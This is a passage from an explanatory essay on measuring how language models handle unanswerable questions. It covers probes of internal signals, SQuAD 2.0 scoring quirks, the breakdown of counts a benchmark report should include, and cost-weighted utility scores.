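| Never | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Always | 74% | 57% | 76% | 78% |
| Random 35% | 26% | 20% | 27% | 27% |
| 35% chosen by the probe | 42% | 14% | 41% | 16% |

Llama challenged 57% of the sound questions, in one case by denying that Neosporin is an antibiotic. Qwen challenged sound questions slightly more often than false ones. The instruction mostly made the models more likely to object, much as a prompt can make a model more likely to abstain.

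Llama's challenges were more selective when the probe decided when to give it the instruction. If a quarter of questions had false presuppositions, as in *CREPE* as a whole, 50% of its challenges would be justified with the probe, compared with 30% if it always received the instruction. The information inside the model is therefore useful but far from reliable.

### Two meanings of ability

Whether these models "can" recognize unanswerable questions depends on what ability means. It could mean that the relevant information is present in a model's activations, or that the model reliably abstains on unanswerable questions and answers the others under ordinary conditions.

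The best argument for the first meaning is that it predicts how much a small change could improve a model's responses. Judged by its responses to the ordinary prompt, Flan-UL2 was poor at detecting SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions, but adding one hint doubled its F1. Someone deciding whether to retrain a model or just rewrite the prompt would want to know that the model already had the information.

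The evidence that models can tell that a question is unanswerable is strongest when researchers show that an internal signal of this affects behavior. Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, studied 11 models on math and code questions that break a formal rule, such as asking for the cotangent of −540°, which is undefined. A single direction in the activations separated these from valid questions with an average AUROC of 0.939 before the models began to respond. Adding that direction to Mistral 7B's activations made it object to valid questions 33 to 35 percentage points more often than adding a random direction did. Du and Hu use "knows" to mean only that such a signal is present, whether or not the model acts on it.

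The effect was weaker on pairs of SQuAD 2.0 questions, ranging from 4 to 24 points across four models. A signal that makes a model abstain doesn't necessarily make it abstain only on unanswerable questions. When Lavi and colleagues added their unanswerability direction at high strength, abstention rose to 96.8% on unanswerable questions and 95.2% on answerable ones.

The strongest argument for the second meaning is that users receive only the response. A probe that could have flagged the question does not help a patient who gets an invented dosage. A probe also learns from hundreds of labeled examples that the model doesn't have, and it may combine features that the model computes for other purposes into a distinction that the model never makes. Llama 3.1 8B's activations separated false premises from sound ones with an AUROC of 0.73, but a user who asked the model to check premises would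 have received objections to most sound questions.

A benchmark score measures a model's behavior on one set of questions with one prompt. High abstention recall with little over-abstention is also evidence that the model represents some difference between answerable and unanswerable questions, though that difference may only be in their wording. Low abstention recall is much weaker evidence about what the model represents, as Flan-UL2's results with and without the hint show.

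A plausible-answer score says less still, because it is the same whether the model missed the gap or registered it and answered anyway.

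## What a benchmark report should break down

A plausible-answer score is much easier to interpret when the report also includes the six counts behind it. The table below lists these counts for the two hypothetical models compared earlier, Model A and its retrained version, Model B. It covers the 1,000 unanswerable questions from that comparison and adds 1,000 answerable ones.

| Question | Response | Model A | Model B | Change |
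|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable | Correct answer | 800 | 830 | +30 |
| Answerable | Wrong answer | 120 | 130 | +10 |
| Answerable | Abstention | 80 | 40 | −40 |
| Unanswerable | Abstention | 600 | 500 | −100 |
| Unanswerable | Plausible answer | 220 | 265 | +45 |
| Unanswerable | Other answer | 180 | 235 | +55 |

All the usual rates follow from these counts.

| Rate | Calculation | Model A | Model B |
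|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on answerable questions | Correct answers / 1,000 | 80.0% | 83.0% |
| Over-abstention | Abstentions on answerable questions / 1,000 | 8.0% | 4.0% |
| Accuracy on attempted answers | Correct / (correct + wrong), answerable questions only | 87.0% | 86.5% |
| Abstention recall | Abstentions on unanswerable questions / 1,000 | 60.0% | 50.0% |
| Plausible-answer score | Plausible answers / 1,000 | 22.0% | 26.5% |
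| Conditional match rate | Plausible / (plausible + other) | 55.0% | 53.0% |
| Coverage | All answers / 2,000 | 66.0% | 73.0% |
| Composite score | (Correct answers + correct abstentions) / 2,000 | 70.0% | 66.5% |

B's composite score fell by 3.5 points, and it was right slightly less often when it attempted an answerable question. A paper that reported only B's gains of 3 points in accuracy and 4.5 points on plausible answers would make B seem to have become better at finding phrases that fit a question.

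B mainly differs from A in answering more questions. It gave 140 more answers, 100 of them to unanswerable questions, where every answer is wrong. The other 40 added 30 correct answers and 10 wrong ones, a success rate of 75%, compared with 87% for A's answers. A lower answering threshold would have this effect, because the extra answers would be ones the model was less sure of.

The bell-curve formulas from signal detection give the same result. If A's threshold fell until A abstained on half of the unanswerable questions, as B did, A would abstain on about 49 answerable ones, compared with B's 40. That difference of nine is within sampling error, so there is no clear sign that B is better than A at separating the two kinds of question.

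B could still be the better model for users who ask few unanswerable questions. If only 10% of questions were unanswerable, B's composite score would be 79.7 and A's would be 78.0. The two models would tie if about 23% were unanswerable.

### Why two or three of the counts aren't enough

Two models with almost the same abstention recall can differ widely in how often they abstain on answerable questions. In *Revealing Weaknesses of Vietnamese Language Models Through Unanswerable Questions*, Tran, Do and colleagues (2023) tested four models on 280 answerable and 280 unanswerable questions about health news. WikiBERT abstained on 34.6% of the unanswerable questions and PhoBERT on 33.6%. But WikiBERT abstained on 18.2% of the answerable ones, compared with 4.3% for PhoBERT.

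Error rates calculated over all questions have the opposite problem, because a model can lower them by abstaining. Rath tested this by taking one model's recorded responses to questions about stereotypes and changing 5% of its answers to abstentions. The usual bias score showed a false improvement in 99% of the simulations, compared with 12% for a score calculated only on the answered questions. A report that uses the second score still needs to include coverage, the share of questions the model answered.

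### What else belongs in the report

Baselines show how much of a score can be earned without skill. With equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, always abstaining gives a composite score of 50, only 20 points below A's. If A had to answer every question, it would score at most 44, even if it were right on all 80 answerable questions it had declined. Baselines are even more useful for abstention F1, which combines the precision and recall of abstentions. Always abstaining scores 0.67, below A's 0.71 but above B's 0.65.

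Results at several thresholds, or from several prompts if a chatbot has no visible threshold, let readers compare models at the same coverage.

The report should also explain how the researchers chose the threshold and the prompt, and how many others they tried. Wording can change abstention a lot, so a team that tries ten prompts and publishes the best result can report a gain without changing the model. Choosing the prompt and threshold on separate data prevents this. As a further safeguard, Moon fixed the hypotheses and tests before grading any responses and logged later changes, although outsiders can verify only part of that record.

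Results by question type can show where a gain comes from, if the report gives the number of questions in each type. Tran, Do and colleagues compared two models trained only on Vietnamese with two trained on many languages. For each type of unanswerable question, they counted how often both models in each pair wrongly tried to answer.

| Change that made the question unanswerable | Questions | Both Vietnamese models answered | Both multilingual models answered |
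|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 1,168 | 17.2% | 14.0% |
| Reversed a relation between two entities | 138 | 29.0% | 13.0% |
| Swapped modifiers | 91 | 13.2% | 19.8% |
| Swapped adverbial clauses | 21 | 38.1% | 33.3% |

The overall gap is 3.2 points, but the gap is large on reversed relations, where the Vietnamese pair failed on 40 questions and the multilingual pair on 18. If the questions are independent, McNemar's test gives a z of at least 2.9, however much the two sets of failures overlap. On swapped modifiers, the Vietnamese pair did better, with 12 failures against 18. Depending on the overlap, z could range from 1.1 to 2.4, so the published percentages aren't enough to tell whether the Vietnamese pair's advantage here is more than chance. The five-point gap on adverbial clauses comes from a single question.

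Paired intervals would have resolved the uncertain case, so the report should include them or the number of questions that changed in each direction.

A benchmark report should include repeated runs alongside the intervals. For most of the models in the main comparison, Rath ran the questions five times and the training three times.

Grading needs to be checked separately. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that, on short factual questions, a response that fails exact match may be a valid answer missing from the reference list. A failed match therefore doesn't show that the model made something up. The program that extracts answers can also create errors. A common fallback for multiple-choice tests takes the first A, B or C anywhere in a response as the answer. Rath found that this rule would have corrupted up to 91% of the extracted answers for the worst-affected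 models, nearly always by recording an "A".

Scores also depend on the definition of abstention. Moon scored one model's results in two ways at a threshold of 0.75, and the scores differed by 0.309. Most of that gap, 0.273, came from how each method identified abstentions. One used a language model's judgment of the whole reply, and the other looked for an abstaining phrase in the first sentence. A report should therefore define abstention and give the grader's agreement with human labels for each model.

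Finally, researchers should release each question's identifier, the model's response and its grade. Other people can then run a paired test, group the questions by article, correct bad labels or count plausible answers without running the model again. But published questions can end up in training data. Artificial Analysis publishes some of its AA-Omniscience questions and keeps others private, so scores on the two sets can be compared. When version 1.1 launched, 86 models' net scores on the public and private questions had a correlation of 0.991 and differed by 0.2 points on average. This suggests that publishing the questions had not noticeably raised those models' scores, but the public questions will have had more time to enter later models' training data.

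### What the official SQuAD 2.0 script calculates

The official scoring program, *evaluate-v2.0.py*, reports separate scores for answerable questions ("HasAns") and unanswerable ones ("NoAns"). Hugging Face's *squad v2*, a widely available version of the same scorer, also reports both. A paper that gives only the overall score has therefore usually left out results its authors already had.

You still can't recover all six counts from those two scores. For Model A, the script would print 80.0 for answerable questions and 60.0 for unanswerable ones. The other 200 answerable questions could have any mix of wrong answers and abstentions. If A answered all 200 incorrectly, its accuracy on attempted answers would be 80% instead of 87%. The script also doesn't use the plausible answers, although they are in the dataset.

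The scoring script counts only a blank response as an abstention. A chatbot that replies "The passage does not say" gets no credit unless someone first converts its reply to a blank. The script also removes articles and punctuation before comparing texts, so a reply of only "the" would count as a correct abstention.

If a system gives each question a probability of having no answer, the script also looks for the best threshold for abstaining. It starts from the score for abstaining on everything, then adds the system's answers one at a time, beginning with the questions most likely to be answerable. Each correct answer to an answerable question raises the score, and each answer to an unanswerable one lowers it by a point. The script keeps the highest score and the threshold that produced it.

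The search for the best threshold uses the labels of the questions being scored, so the result can't be lower than the score at any threshold chosen in advance. With one threshold and almost 12,000 questions, the boost is probably small, but many reported gains are also small. The "best" score also can't fall below 50.1 on the development set, because that is the score for always abstaining.

Several thresholds may also tie for the best score. In the earlier ten-question example, three thresholds tie if the system correctly answers every answerable question it attempts.

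| Lowest confidence answered | Composite score | Abstention recall | Over-abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 80% | 100% | 40% |
| 0.60 | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| 0.40 | 80% | 60% | 0% |

Among thresholds tied for the best score, the script would keep the first, which is the most cautious. Someone who saw only the best score and its threshold wouldn't know that the system could score just as well without declining any answerable questions.

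### Newer tools and reports

Researchers now often run older benchmarks through general testing frameworks, which can drop some of the detail in the results. Inspect, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, includes a version of Rajpurkar and colleagues' SQuAD 2.0 as a single task, in which the model should reply "unanswerable" when the passage has no answer. The documentation describes exact match, F1 and simple accuracy over all the questions, but not separate scores for answerable and unanswerable questions. A user could probably work those out from a run's logs.

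Using a word for abstention also changes what F1 means. Under the official script, an abstention scores 0 or 1. If Inspect cleans up text as that script does, a model that replies "The question is unanswerable" would fail exact match and get an F1 of 0.5, because one of the three words left after removing "The" matches. Two models that abstain equally often could then get different scores because one uses fuller sentences.

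AbstentionBench has a different gap. Kirichenko and colleagues released precision, recall and F1 for abstentions, but no label for each response. Precision and recall are more informative than F1 alone, because together with the number of questions they reveal over-abstention:

abstentions on answerable questions = abstentions on unanswerable questions × (1 / precision − 1)

Model A's precision is 88.2%, so the formula gives 600 × (1 / 0.882 − 1), or about 80, as in the table of counts. But nobody can run a paired test on the released scores or check which labels caused a model's errors. The results also cover only 88% of the possible combinations of model and test item, so two models' averages may come from different items, and a model could rank higher because its average leaves out a hard item. Kirichenko and colleagues released their code, so others can rerun the tests on models that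 are still available.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 contains a real counterpart to Model B. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on the public AA-Omniscience questions, without web search, and graded each response as correct, incorrect or an abstention. Mythos 5.1 abstained less than Mythos 5 and gave more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net score, the share correct minus the share incorrect, was 0.57, which was slightly below Mythos 5's but within the error bars.

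The newer model had higher accuracy but also made more errors, so reporting only one of those figures would have been misleading. Anthropic published the breakdown next to the net score, so readers can see that the change was largely in how often the model answered. The benchmark has no unanswerable questions, so the result covers only the first three of the six counts.

### The case for one headline number

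People choosing a model need a way to rank the options, and six counts don't provide one. Developers also tend to improve whatever score a leaderboard ranks by. If the headline number is accuracy, it rewards guessing, even when other figures appear below it.

A better headline number would state what each kind of mistake costs. Let C be the number of correct answers, W the number of wrong answers (including every answer to an unanswerable question), O the number of abstentions on answerable questions and N the total number of questions. If an error costs L points and a needless abstention costs M, the average utility is

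U = (C − L × W − M × O) / N

When M is 0, a model that always abstains scores 0, as in Moon's version of the measure. The two hypothetical models can score at most 0.5, because half of the questions have no correct answer.

| Cost of an error (L) | Cost of a needless abstention (M) | Always abstaining | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.400 | 0.415 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.140 | 0.100 |
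| 3 | 0 | 0 | −0.380 | −0.530 |
| 1 | 3 | −1.500 | 0.020 | 0.040 |

B had 30 more correct answers, 40 fewer needless abstentions and 110 more wrong answers. It therefore scores higher whenever 30 + 40M is greater than 110L, where M is the penalty for a needless abstention and L is the penalty for a wrong answer. If M is zero, B scores higher only when L is less than about 0.27 points. A penalty close to that might suit a search tool whose users check every result, but it would not suit a system that gives drug doses.

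The SQuAD 2.0 composite score also sets penalties for errors, though they are harder to see, so the objection that any choice of penalties is arbitrary applies to it too. Compared with abstaining, answering an unanswerable question loses a point, while giving a wrong answer to an answerable one loses nothing, and few people would choose those penalties deliberately.

It is also unfair to penalize a model for errors without stating the penalty in the prompt. OpenAI points out that some exams for people penalize wrong answers, as India's JEE and NEET entrance exams do and the American SAT once did. It wants established tests, such as the coding benchmark SWE-bench, to state a penalty too. Adding separate hallucination tests instead would leave the main leaderboards rewarding guesses.

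A stronger objection is that users differ in how much risk they will accept. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) criticizes training rewards with a fixed penalty because they build in one attitude to risk, and a headline utility has the same limitation. Some users may also want to penalize plausible answers more than other errors, because they are harder to notice.

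A low utility doesn't show its cause either. In Moon's main experiment, all 12 checkpoints scored worse than always abstaining when the threshold was 0.75. Some versions of OLMo 3 abstained on as many as 70% of the questions, while versions of Tulu 3 abstained on only 5% or 6%. The models might have lacked knowledge or chosen badly which questions to answer, and the utility doesn't distinguish between these causes.

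A report can therefore reasonably lead with a single number if it also gives the scoring penalties, the mix of questions, the always-abstain score, an uncertainty interval and the six counts. Readers who disagree with the penalties can then apply their own to the counts. Artificial Analysis comes fairly close to this, though its questions all have answers. It shows its net score beside accuracy, hallucination rate and results by subject.

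### What to ask about an unexplained gain

The first three questions usually need only the paper itself, while the last three may need its data or a new experiment.

1. Which response earns the credit? If it is the plausible answer, a higher score means more errors, and abstention recall is the figure to look for.
2. Did the model's abstentions on answerable questions change too? If it now abstains more on both kinds of question, or less on both, compare the models at the same coverage before crediting either with better judgment.
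3. Did both models get the same questions, prompt and grader, and did the researchers choose each threshold in the same way?
4. How many questions changed in each direction? Check whether the gap is still clear after grouping the questions by article, and whether it appears again when the researchers repeat the training.
5. Which questions account for the gain? Reading 20 or 30 of those that changed may be enough to reveal bad labels or a giveaway word such as "never".
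6. Does the gain also appear on unanswerable questions that someone made in a different way, without a loss on the answerable questions in the same test?
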